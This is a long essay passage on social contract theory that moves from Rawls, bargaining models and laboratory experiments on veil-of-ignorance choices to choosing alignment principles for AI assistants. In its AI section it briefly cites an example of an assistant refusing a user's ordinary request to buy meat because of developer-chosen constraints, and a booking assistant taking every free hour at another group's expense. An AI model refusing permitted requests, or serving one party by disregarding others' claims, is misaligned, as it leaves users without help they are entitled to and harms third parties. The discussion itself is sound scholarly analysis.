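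Rawls responded by limiting the parties to choosing political principles for society's main institutions. These principles should not depend on any particular religion or moral philosophy, so each citizen can look for reasons to support them within her own wider view. A believer might support religious freedom because faith is worthless unless people come to it freely, while a follower of John Stuart Mill might support it because people develop best when they can choose how to live. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. He distinguished it from a truce like the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side tolerated the other only as long as it lacked the power to win.

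This approach works well for people who share political principles but have different reasons for them. It doesn't help those who want the state to enforce their faith, because the consensus covers only views that Rawls counted as reasonable. It also doesn't settle who gets the flute. Rawls later accepted that reasonable citizens would support a family of liberal conceptions of justice, with his own as only one member. His constitutional essentials included the basic liberties and a social minimum, but not the difference principle.

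Ryan Muldoon, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on the veil, thinks Rawls still assumed too much agreement. Scott's symposium on Muldoon's 2016 book, both titled *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, brings him together with four critics. Muldoon points out there that nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether it covers killing embryos, animals or enemy soldiers. One critic, Gerald Gaus, defends Rawls's aim, which he takes to be a point of view that democratic citizens share, not a view from nowhere. But Gaus agrees that such a point of view yields little beyond very general principles. He thinks Rawls reached more definite ones only by assuming a fairly egalitarian outlook, which excludes many citizens.

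### Bargaining over social rules

Muldoon proposes instead that people bargain openly with all their values intact. They begin by looking for any moral beliefs they already share, and these limit what they may agree to. They then bargain over rights, and everyone has a veto. Finally they live under the rules, try out different ways of life, and return to the first stage with what they have learned. They need to agree on the rules but not on the reasons for them.

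Scott gives the example of Devils Tower in Wyoming, which climbers use and the Lakota hold sacred. A Lakota believer may care much more about having the place to herself during rituals than about a right to preach in public, and would give up some other public good to get it. A uniform list of religious rights doesn't allow this exchange. In Muldoon's terms, the price of a right is what other people lose when someone exercises it, and anyone who wants the right has to compensate them.

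Bargaining over several issues at once can help when no single issue allows a deal. Suppose gambling nights would benefit A by 5 and harm B by 4, while a rule keeping the neighbourhood quiet on Sundays would benefit B by 6 and harm A by 2. Each measure alone makes one group worse off, and that group would veto it. Together they leave A better off by 3 and B by 2. But this works only if B is willing to accept gambling in exchange for something else.

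Some people will also refuse a deal because of who else benefits. In Scott's symposium, Fred D'Agostino argues that many citizens now despise their opponents so much that the opponents' gains cancel their own. Suppose cooperation would produce 20 units of benefit, and each side subtracts a fraction of the other's share from its own. If the fraction is a half, an even split leaves each with 10 − 5 = 5. If each side subtracts everything the other gets, no split leaves both better off. Muldoon largely accepts the point. He hopes people will come to value diversity for benefits such as greater wealth, new music or better food, but doesn't expect everyone to do so.

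Southwood, in *Contractualism and radical pluralism*, doubts that bargaining over goods is a useful model for bargaining over institutions. Southwood might buy cheese from a supporter of the French far-right politician Marine Le Pen if it were good enough, but would not therefore negotiate immigration policy with her. Southwood also can't see how a whole society could bargain over its basic structure, and suspects that Muldoon's agreement is really hypothetical. The agreement may also be unstable. Muldoon has no equivalent of Gauthier's proviso, so people who lost out through past injustice have a reason to break the rules when they can. And if the rules are always open to renegotiation, nobody can plan far ahead.

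Muldoon can partly answer the point about cheese. People who would never negotiate about immigration alone may do so when the talks also cover schools, taxes and policing. They depend on one another in so many areas that a group which refuses every compromise has a lot to lose. The objection about past injustice is harder to answer. Muldoon says that an equal veto pushes the parties towards a fairer deal, but a group that urgently needs an agreement can't use its veto as freely as a group that is comfortable without one.

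Southwood's more basic objection is that a bargain takes people's attitudes as given, including prejudiced and irrational ones, and so makes concessions to them. In Scott's symposium, Cynthia Stark makes the related point that a theorist has to choose between including everyone and obtaining principles with moral authority. If the bargainers accept no moral constraints, they have prudential reasons to agree and perhaps a duty to keep their word, but their agreement doesn't show that its terms are just. Muldoon replies that every political theory faces this choice, and that the more morality a theorist assumes, the fewer people have a reason to accept the result. Muldoon seems right, but the reply explains why people might live by an agreement without explaining why its terms would be just.

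Southwood proposes to separate the people who choose from the people they choose for. The idea comes from the example of a squash player who is such a bad loser that, if he went over to shake his opponent's hand, he would punch him. A perfectly rational version of the player would shake hands himself, but would advise the real player to stay away. Similarly, ideally rational contractors could choose principles for people who disagree as deeply as we do, taking into account that some principles would provoke conflict. Careful deliberation would rid the contractors themselves of our prejudices.

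This deals with prejudice better than letting it influence the bargain, but it works only for disagreements that come from bad reasoning. The three claims to the flute would survive any amount of scrutiny, so ideal contractors might disagree about them just as we do.

### Disagreement about who counts

Muldoon mentions abortion as a case in which people disagree about who counts as a person as well as what to do. None of these methods represents that disagreement well. As with animals, the theorist has to decide who counts before a bargain or a choice behind the veil can begin, and that decision largely determines the result. Dora and Emil could average their estimates of how much a fetus matters, but a person who thinks abortion is murder has no reason to accept an average that gives the fetus 60 per cent of a right to life.

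Rawls tried to deal with abortion through political values alone. In a footnote to *Political Liberalism*, he wrote that any reasonable balance of respect for human life, the continuation of society and the equality of women would give a woman a qualified right to end a pregnancy in the first three months. He later said that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument.

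## What people choose and approve in experiments

Harsanyi and Rawls each reasoned about what people behind a veil of ignorance would choose, and they reached different answers. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) attribute the disagreement to this method. They doubt that one philosopher can understand other people's values and experiences well enough to predict what a group would agree on after discussion. They propose putting people in conditions that approximate impartiality and treating what they agree on as evidence of what is fair.

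An experiment can show how people reason under a procedure described to them. It can't show that the principle they pick is right unless choosing it under that procedure helps to make it right, which is a philosophical claim. Rawls stipulates how the parties in his original position reason, so a volunteer who prefers a high average income doesn't refute him.

The veil of ignorance in laboratory experiments is also thin. Volunteers still know their sex, their religion and whether they like to gamble, and the worst outcome for them is usually earning a few dollars less. Rawls recommended maximin for choices in which some outcomes are intolerable, and no ethical experiment can include such outcomes. But experiments can test his claims about real people, such as which principles they would resent living under, and bargaining theorists' claims about what negotiators will settle for.

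### Choosing an income distribution

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions drawn from Rawls, that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle. Students in groups of five learned about four principles. The first, the difference principle, maximised the lowest income. The second maximised the average income, the third maximised the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and the fourth maximised the average while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. Each group discussed the principles and had to choose one unanimously. The experimenters then paid each member according to an income drawn at random from a distribution that fitted the group's principle, so nobody knew during the discussion whether she would be rich or poor.

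The groups agreed on a principle, as Rawls expected. But more than three-quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose the difference principle. Polish researchers repeated the early experiments with similar results.

Rawls called principles of this kind intuitionistic, because they balance several values without a rule for weighing them. In the earlier tax example, a minimum of 11 leads to the low tax, 15 to the moderate tax, and 19 to the high tax. A group that agrees on the principle still has to agree on the minimum, and that can reopen much of the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. The list of options may also have affected what people chose, since an average with a minimum looks like a compromise between the others, and people often like compromises.

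Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who defends the difference principle as the choice of prudent people. The volunteers wanted protection against the worst outcomes, but they also cared about what they could gain above the minimum, as critics of maximin had said most people would.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested whether people would still accept their principle after working under it. In later sessions, volunteers earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the experimenters taxed and redistributed their earnings. The volunteers continued to support the principle. People who had helped to choose it worked more productively than people who had it imposed on them, and the difference was clearest among those who received money from the others. This fits Rawls's idea that people keep an agreement more willingly when they can see it as their own, although an hour of proofreading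 is a weak test of commitment.

### Veils for particular dilemmas

Rawls meant his veil for the basic structure of society, but psychologists have tried it on smaller questions. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Some participants first asked themselves what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six, which would give them a five-in-six chance of surviving if the person was pushed and a one-in-six chance otherwise. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, about 38 per cent approved of pushing, compared with 24 per cent of people who had not done the exercise.

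The exercise also led participants to make more utilitarian choices in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real decision between a more and a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations, such as that participants were only sticking to their first answer, or that any exercise in probability or in seeing another person's point of view would have had the same effect.

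In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that these findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. But their argument depends largely on the equal chances, as Harsanyi's argument for the highest average does. Maximin gives no guidance on the footbridge, because somebody dies whatever happens. Most of the participants who did the exercise still did not approve of pushing. They may have thought that what they would want for themselves doesn't determine what they are allowed to do to someone else.

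The evidence that a veil reduces bias is more convincing. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked whether a younger or an older patient should get a scarce ventilator. They ran the study with 414 participants and repeated it with 1,276. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the younger patient, but supported it after imagining that they didn't know their own age.

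Suppose the patients are 25 and 65, and either would live to 80 with the ventilator and die at once without it. Someone with an equal chance of being either can expect 27.5 more years if the younger patient gets it and 7.5 if the older one does. Maximin over the length of a whole life gives the same answer, since it is worse to die at 25 than at 65. People can therefore accept this use of the veil without taking sides between Harsanyi and Rawls. It is also the job that Muldoon and colleagues thought a veil could do, which is to remove disagreement that comes from self-interest. (Researchers have since used similar exercises to choose principles for an AI assistant.)

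### Which description of the veil?

The researchers in these experiments decided what the participants would know. Bruner and Lindauer (2020) note in *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?* that earlier studies fairly consistently found that the exact circumstances of the choice affect which arrangements people endorse, even when nearly everyone in a given setting agrees. Unanimity in one laboratory therefore doesn't show that people would agree on the same principle under a different veil.

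Bruner and Lindauer asked which description of the original position people find most attractive. Their evidence suggests that no single description can fill the role contract theorists want it to, so a theorist who hoped to settle disputes about distribution by first agreeing on a fair procedure would also have to settle disagreement about which procedure is fair.

The experiment also showed no robust relationship between how people ranked the descriptions and how they ranked principles of distribution. Some prominent theorists had expected egalitarians to prefer whichever veil leads to equality. The result partly helps Rawls, because if people don't pick a procedure for producing the result they already favour, their views about procedures may independently support a principle. But it also means that many people will like a procedure and dislike its result. They will then have to revise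 one view or the other, as Rawls recommends, and the experiment doesn't show which one they should revise.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Bargaining solutions are easier to test than the original position, because a researcher can calculate what each one predicts. In a 1975 experiment, Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had pairs of people divide small sums face to face. In one version, they divided a dollar. In another, they divided a dollar but the second person could receive at most 60 cents. In the third, they divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to the first person and one cent to the second. The predictions below assume that each person's utility rises in proportion to the money she receives. Amounts are in cents, with the first person's share listed first.

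| What the pair divided | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | Equal money | What the pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| A dollar, with a limit of 60 for the second person | 50 / 50 | 62.5 / 37.5 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 60 chips of unequal value | 60 / 30 | 60 / 30 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 |

The limit of 60 cents works like the fire regulation in the shared hall. It didn't change what the pairs agreed on, which supports Nash's independence condition against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Gauthier's rule. The way pairs divided the chips counts against all of these theories. Under invariance, each person should get 30 chips, even though a chip is worth twice as much to one as to the other. The pairs instead gave 20 chips to the person whose chips were worth more and 40 to the other, which made their earnings equal.

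A defender of Nash can reply that money isn't utility. If the participants cared about equality as well as money, their utilities were not what the researchers assumed. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided part of this problem in 1979 by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning her own prize, and losers got nothing. If we set the utility of winning at 1 and of losing at 0, a person's expected utility is her chance of winning, whatever the prize is worth to her. The Nash solution gives each person 50 tickets.

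When the participants knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally. When both knew that one could win $1.25 and the other $3.75, their agreements shifted towards giving more tickets to the person with the smaller prize. A division of 75 to 25 would have made their expected winnings equal, at about 94 cents each. The two situations are the same bargain in Nash's theory, but the participants evidently treated them differently because knowing both prizes let them make an interpersonal comparison, at least in dollars.

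Levine and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which the Nash solution predicts people's divisions well and people consider those divisions fair. They illustrate the solution with ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving the second person all ten tokens produces the largest total, while the Nash solution gives each person five, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. Levine and colleagues think the Nash division is probably closer to what most people would call fair, and it probably is closer than giving one person nothing. But Nydegger and Owen's pairs might well have given the first person about two-thirds of the tokens, so that each person got $6.67.

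People may also call a division fair because they have already settled on it. In a 1993 experiment, Binmore and colleagues first had people practise against computers programmed to favour one of several bargaining solutions. The participants then bargained with one another, and afterwards the researchers asked them what would have been fair. Participants tended to name something close to what their own group had ended up doing. Schelling and Binmore would both expect this, since each thinks that custom helps to select agreements. The result weakens the use of people's approval as independent support for a bargaining solution.

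### Moral judgment as imagined bargaining

People make most moral judgments without actually negotiating. Levine and colleagues propose, in a theory they call resource-rational contractualism, that people still try to approximate what a negotiation would produce. Ideally, everyone affected would bargain over the case at hand, but this usually takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts that save enough of both to justify some loss of accuracy. They can imagine the bargain or reuse an old one instead of talking. They can also agree on something more general than the case at hand, either how much each person's welfare should count or a rule for a whole class of actions.

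| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | Someone imagines the negotiation | Someone reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Two friends split a taxi fare | Would my colleague mind if I took one of her granola bars? | The professor let me off for being late last time |
| The weight of each person's welfare | A health agency debates its priorities | Would she feel that I value her enough? | Parents who treat their children equally cut a cake |
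| A kind of action | Fishermen set limits for a shared fishery | What if everybody did that? | The rules at this pool are probably the same as at the last one |

Psychologists have usually treated weighing people's welfare and following rules as rival ways of thinking. In this theory, both are substitutes for agreement that take less effort. This explains some things that concern for total welfare alone doesn't. A teacher will make sacrifices for a pupil at school that he wouldn't make during the holidays, because he took on a duty to her in a particular setting. A promise normally binds until the other person releases us from it, even if breaking it would do slightly more good.

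Much of the direct evidence concerns imagined negotiation, or "virtual bargaining". Levine et al. (2024) propose that people use it to decide when they may break a rule, including informal rules such as "don't lie". In one case, someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue, but the neighbour cannot be reached. Participants' judgments depended on how much of the money the neighbour would get. A model of what the neighbour would have agreed to fitted their answers better than a model based on rules or on total welfare.

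The study shows that people think about consent, but consent and the Nash solution are different standards. Suppose the offer is $10,000 and the neighbour would accept a blue house for any payment over $1,000. If both parties value each dollar equally, the Nash solution would give him $5,500, which is his $1,000 plus half of the remaining $9,000. Someone who thinks $2,000 is enough and someone who insists on $5,500 are both considering what the neighbour would accept, but only the second is using the Nash solution.

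The theory also implies that moral judgments reflect bargaining power. Levine and colleagues expect people to feel stronger obligations to those with many alternative relationships than to those with few. Yet they accept that many people condemn an employer who offers terrible terms to a worker with no alternative. They suggest that people may be applying a rule that a whole society would agree to for many situations, in which each person is sometimes strong and sometimes weak, or doesn't know which she will be. This explanation is sensible, but people who don't know whether they will be strong or weak are behind a veil of ignorance. The theory then uses bargaining to explain why people accept unequal deals and something like the original position to explain why they object to them.

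### The exchange of June 2026

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory on 25 June 2026. Malter and Metcalfe report in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral* that they asked people directly about two scenarios with a supposedly rational outcome. Over 80 per cent judged the Nash outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other.

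This is a problem for anyone who thinks people approve of whatever rational bargainers would do. But two scenarios can't show how common the problem is, and Levine and colleagues had already conceded that some bargains strike people as unjust. Malter and Metcalfe also refer to both Nash's bargaining solution and Nash equilibria, which are different. In Gauthier's coin game, both players showing tails is an equilibrium that gives them $1 each, but if they could make a binding agreement, they would show heads and get $2 each. People who condemn an equilibrium may therefore be condemning the players' failure to reach that agreement.

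Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that Levine and colleagues' theory combines contractarianism and contractualism. Levine and colleagues do this openly, using "contractualist" for any theory that bases morality on some form of agreement. But the two traditions predict different judgments. Suppose people read about the shared hall and say how many hours A should get, and then learn that B has found a church room it can use if the talks fail. They should now give A fewer hours if they think like Gauthier's bargainers, but the same number if they think like choosers behind a veil. A theory that allows both answers doesn't yet predict which one people will give.

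The commentary with the veil and the deal in its title is about how people identify and follow rules. It argues that people must first decide whether a situation calls for a rule. They probably decide that it does when a failure to coordinate would have serious consequences, as in air traffic control, or when they are in public among strangers whose preferences they don't know. They then either look for an existing rule or work out a plausible one. The commentary predicts that people will try harder to follow a rule they believe is real, and will excuse themselves more easily from one they have only imagined. If that is right, ordinary people share some of Dworkin's doubts about hypothetical agreements.

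Imagined bargains have another weakness. Mullen and Bauman (2026) point out in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* that, in research on real negotiations, people overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will agree with it, and can misunderstand the other side even after negotiating. Someone who imagines a negotiation alone, with nobody to object, is therefore likely to imagine one that goes well for her. The ventilator experiments suggest that a veil can correct this kind of bias, at least when people agree to use it. Mullen and Bauman add that people who think a procedure was fair often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject, and that a complete theory would have to explain how people judge whether existing power is just.

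Levine and colleagues used the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate how people renegotiate their standards. Strict rules about isolation and masks gradually gained exceptions, such as for small groups whose members met only one another. In *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, Fu and Mei reply that the pandemic left people in lasting disagreement, which they attribute to social identity, emotion and the tendency to look for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. Both descriptions may be accurate, since friends can agree on new rules among themselves while the public becomes more divided. The theory explains agreement among friends better than it explains public division, and Levine and colleagues say they mainly want to explain decisions within small groups.

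Lieder, Cheung and Maier raise a more general difficulty in *What is Morality for?*. A utilitarian can also say that people have limited time and use rules as shortcuts, but to approximate the best overall consequences rather than an agreement. Evidence that people use shortcuts therefore doesn't favour contractualism over utilitarianism. The blue house case is more useful because the two theories disagree about it. If each dollar is worth the same to both people, total welfare is the same however the money is divided, but the neighbour's consent depends on his share.

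In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and her co-authors revise the theory in response to criticisms. Extending the theory may not make it easier to test. If people can bargain, imagine a bargain, follow a rule or reason as if they didn't know their own position, almost any judgment will fit one of these methods. The original article does make some predictions about which method people will use, for example that they will rely less on familiar rules when a case is unusual or a lot is at stake. Yet most people still refuse to push in the footbridge dilemma, which is both unusual and a matter of life and death.

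## Choosing principles for AI systems behind a veil

Suppose groups A and B let an AI assistant handle the hall's bookings. Someone has to decide what it should do when both groups ask for Friday evening, and whether it should book a gambling night at all. The company that built the assistant may have already decided for every hall that uses it. The assistant's stakeholders are everyone whose interests its behaviour affects, including neighbours who never use it, and they are likely to disagree about both questions.

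Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of making a system respect certain constraints from the normative problem of deciding what those constraints should be. Developers can train a system on people's ratings of its answers or on a written list of principles, but someone must first decide whose ratings or which principles to use.

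That decision can restrict people who had no part in it. In one of Steingrüber and Baum's examples, an assistant refuses to buy meat for its user because of constraints its developer chose. The developer can't answer the user's complaint by proving that buying meat is wrong, because nobody has a proof that all reasonable people accept. If the user can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat himself, Steingrüber and Baum think nobody has coerced him, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. The complaint is more serious if one assistant has become the standard way to shop. And if A's assistant treats a third party, B, badly, B can't solve the problem by switching assistants.

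### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind proposes the veil of ignorance as one way to choose the constraints. He first considers simpler targets. An AI system could follow its user's instructions, but instructions taken literally can have results the user didn't intend, as in the story of King Midas. It could follow the user's intentions or preferences, but people sometimes want to harm others, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want very little. It could promote the user's interests, but a user may benefit from stealing. Gabriel concludes that a system should follow moral principles, which can leave plenty of room for users' instructions while limiting what they may ask for.

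Gabriel asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI systems when people will go on disagreeing about morality. He does not think developers should look for the true moral theory and build it in, because he doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even if someone did find the true theory, she probably couldn't persuade everyone else with evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose her values on them.

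He takes three answers from political theory. Developers could look for principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights. But the rights with the widest support mostly prohibit things, and give a system little guidance about which goals to pursue. Developers could also combine people's views by voting or by adding up their preferences, but individual preferences are often inconsistent, and every method of combining them violates some reasonable condition. Finally, developers could ask what people would choose behind a veil that hid both their social position and their moral beliefs.

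Gabriel expects people behind this veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want humans to keep some control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of that principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off, which on a global scale means the world's poorest people. He adds that they would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that helps run public healthcare.

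Harsanyi's chooser would agree about safety and about actions that benefit nobody, but he would not agree to put the poorest first, and Gabriel's argument gives him no new reason to. Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, resembles utilitarianism, so developers may find it easier to build in a utilitarian principle like Harsanyi's than a system of rights. This matters less for the dispute over maximin, because a developer can in principle reward a system for raising the smallest share instead of the total.

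### The fair treatment of claims

Gabriel later developed the idea of a fair process with Geoff Keeling. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they reject two common proposals, that AI should align with the intentions of the people who direct it and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance to a system that works in many areas and deals with several parties. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected, who hold different values. They propose that AI should instead align with whatever principles a fair process produces.

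The hall example shows how the formula is incomplete. Suppose A's assistant watches the booking page and takes every free hour as soon as it appears. It does what A intends, helps A, and tells no lies. Whether it is harmless depends on whether B had any claim to those hours, which the formula doesn't settle. Honesty can't settle it either. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) uses the familiar case of a murderer who asks whether his victim is hiding in your basement, where lying may be required.

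Gabriel and Keeling discussed the formula in more detail in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They accepted that it had worked well for chatbots. Its proposers had also said that a system should serve the interests of a group, not just one user. But the members of a group have conflicting interests, and some conflicts, such as those over privacy, may need to be settled by rights instead of by weighing benefits and harms.

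In the chapter, alignment involves four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system goes wrong when it favours one of them disproportionately at another's expense. It might manipulate a user for the developer's profit, help a user dominate other people, or restrict a user too much for the sake of a collective goal such as national security. These cases make a useful checklist, since a developer who looks only for harm to society could easily miss the last one. But the checklist can't replace the fair process, because the principles that determine what counts as disproportionate come from that process.

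The process has the same purpose as the original position, but it needn't involve a veil, since people who deliberate in a real meeting know who they are. The chapter lists hypothetical choice as one of four partial models, along with asking people about their values, democratic deliberation, and criticism of existing social practices. Rawls's parties choose one final set of principles for a whole society, while Gabriel and Keeling want principles that are sensitive to context. Their idea of treating claims fairly seems at least as close to Scanlon's test of what no one could reasonably reject as to a choice made in ignorance. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, similarly favour impartial deliberation.

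Steingrüber and Baum raise two difficulties for approaches of this kind. First, the process needs a justification too. Giving everyone an equal vote, for example, rests on a moral assumption that some of those affected might reasonably reject. Second, people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate an AI system, and developers who add to what those people agree on are imposing values again. The second difficulty is especially serious for Gabriel and Keeling, who expect a fair process to give fuller guidance than the formula it replaces.

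### The harvesting game

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which DeepMind researchers, including Gabriel, tested how people choose a principle for an AI assistant behind a veil. The 2,508 participants all lived in the United Kingdom. Each joined a group of four, and each member harvested trees from their own field. Some fields had many more trees than others, and participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest. The other three players were computer programs, though participants in all but one study believed they were people.

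Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that could add to the harvest. The assistant could either "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the richest fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants already knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose behind a veil and learned their field afterwards. Nobody else in the group would find out who had made the decision.

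The researchers reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the chance that someone makes it divided by the chance that she doesn't. For example, if half of the people who knew their position helped the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of those behind the veil did.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that had become costly |
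|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, described in text and charts | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the first study | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played in real time | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels A and B | No significant difference | No significant difference |

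People behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off in four of the five studies. The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval in the first study runs from 2.7 to 37.6, and the estimates from the two largest studies are smaller than the first study's. The exception was the fifth study, in which participants saw charts of what each player would get but no description of the principles. The effect may depend partly on words such as "disadvantaged", although a study of that size could also have missed a small effect.

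The researchers then examined why people made their choices. By their measure of fit, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil in the first study, and political orientation for at most 2.5 per cent. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent. One participant who didn't know which field they would get wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

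Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and doesn't only make them more cautious. The comparison with risk is less decisive than the percentages suggest, because participants explained their choices after seeing the results. Anyone who had helped the worst-off could then call that fair, whatever her motive at the time. In the fourth study, the veil still made participants more likely to help the worst-off when they knew no other person could benefit, which also complicates the fairness explanation.

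### When the veil is lifted

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The researchers were most interested in people who had benefited from their first choice and would now lose by repeating it. In the first three studies, these people were more likely to keep their choice if they had made it behind the veil. Weidinger and colleagues compare this with Rawls's reflective equilibrium, since people still endorsed a principle after learning how it would affect them.

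The second study shows that people who chose behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice only if they had chosen to help the worst-off. Among people who had chosen that principle and then moved to a rich field, 66 per cent of the veiled group kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had always known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and then moved to a poor field, 29 per cent of the veiled group kept their choice, compared with 33 per cent of the others.

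Part of the difference could also arise without the veil changing anyone's values. Someone who knows she has a poor field may choose to help the worst-off because she is one of them, and she will change her mind when she gets a rich field. Behind the veil, people can't choose the principle for that reason, so a larger proportion of those who choose it probably care about fairness, and we would expect them to keep it more often. The result still supports using a veil to find out which principles people hold for reasons other than their own position, but it is weaker evidence that the veil strengthens their commitment. The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to their choice.

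### What a choice between two principles leaves open

Participants could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the harvest. To see why this matters, suppose the four players would harvest 2, 6, 14 and 20 trees without help. The assistant can collect 8 trees if it divides its time between the two poorest fields, or 20 if it divides its time between the two richest. These figures are invented:

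| What the assistant does | The four harvests | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the two poorest fields | 6, 10, 14, 20 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Helps the two richest fields | 2, 6, 24, 30 | 2 | 15.5 |
| Spends equal time in all four | 4, 8, 19, 25 | 4 | 14 |

Someone who follows maximin helps the poorest fields. Someone who wants the highest average with a guaranteed minimum of 4 prefers to divide the assistant's time equally. But if she can only help the poorest or the richest, she has to help the poorest too, because helping the richest leaves someone with 2. A researcher who offers only those two options can't tell these people apart. Buchak's cautious chooser would make the same choice, since with *r*(*p*) = *p*² she values helping the poorest at about 9.6 and helping the richest at about 9.1.

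Most groups in Frohlich and his colleagues' experiments chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and the participants in the harvesting game might well have done the same if given that option. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles, along with equal benefits and equal time for everyone. Weidinger and colleagues' results count against the prediction that people behind a veil will want the largest total, but they don't establish that people want AI to follow the difference principle.

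The game also leaves out many of the conflicts that make alignment difficult. Because outcomes are counted in trees, players don't have to compare one person's privacy with another's safety. Nobody owns the assistant, so no player can claim that it should work for her first, and the researchers suggest studying cases where someone does own it. Participants also knew their own moral beliefs, which the veil Gabriel proposed in 2020 would have hidden. Political orientation had little effect on how people shared out trees, but that is little reason to expect them to agree about an assistant that refuses to buy meat.

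### A language model as the impartial chooser

People can't really forget who they are. A rich person who imagines not knowing her income still has a rich person's memories. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, might come closer to Rawls's chooser. A model has no class, sex or nationality, but its training covers writing by and about many kinds of people. It might reach impartiality through what Neuman calls a "view from everywhere", which combines identities instead of removing them as Rawls did.

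Unlike Rawls's parties, who insist on protection that they may turn out to need, a model without a personal stake has no reason to insure itself and faces no strains of commitment. It is more like the impartial spectator of Adam Smith's moral theory, who judges other people's affairs from outside. A spectator still needs some view about when one person's loss outweighs another's gain, and a model has to get that view from its training.

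Neuman acknowledges that a model's impartial-sounding answers could have several sources. The model might apply a general principle, average the opinions in its training text, reproduce the outlook of educated, English-speaking institutions, or repeat language that its developer rewarded. In the last case, a developer who used the model to choose principles would largely get its own values back, and they would misleadingly appear neutral.

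Neuman proposes experiments to separate these explanations. Researchers would give a model the same dilemma with no assigned identity, with an assigned one, and behind a veil. They could use invented groups, such as Orins and Belans, so that the model couldn't rely on associations with familiar ones. They could also describe a society in which a historically dominant group is now the poorest, or compare models before and after the training that shapes their behaviour.

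The wording of the veil would matter. Suppose there are 90 Orins and 10 poorer Belans, and a policy can give every Orin 2 units of benefit or every Belan 10. With an equal chance of belonging to either group, a chooser expects 1 unit from the first policy and 5 from the second. With an equal chance of being any of the 100 people, she expects 1.8 units from the first and 1 from the second. A model that favours the Belans might be giving priority to the worst-off, or it might be maximising its expected benefit after misreading the chances.

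Earlier evidence suggests that wording can have a large effect. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly between people who valued them differently, and compared the results with human answers. One of their illustrations has three goods. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25:

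| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third good | First good | 35, 35 | Equal value |
| First good | Second good | 45, 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| First good | Second and third goods | 45, 65 | Highest minimum |
| First and third goods | Second good | 80, 40 | Largest total |

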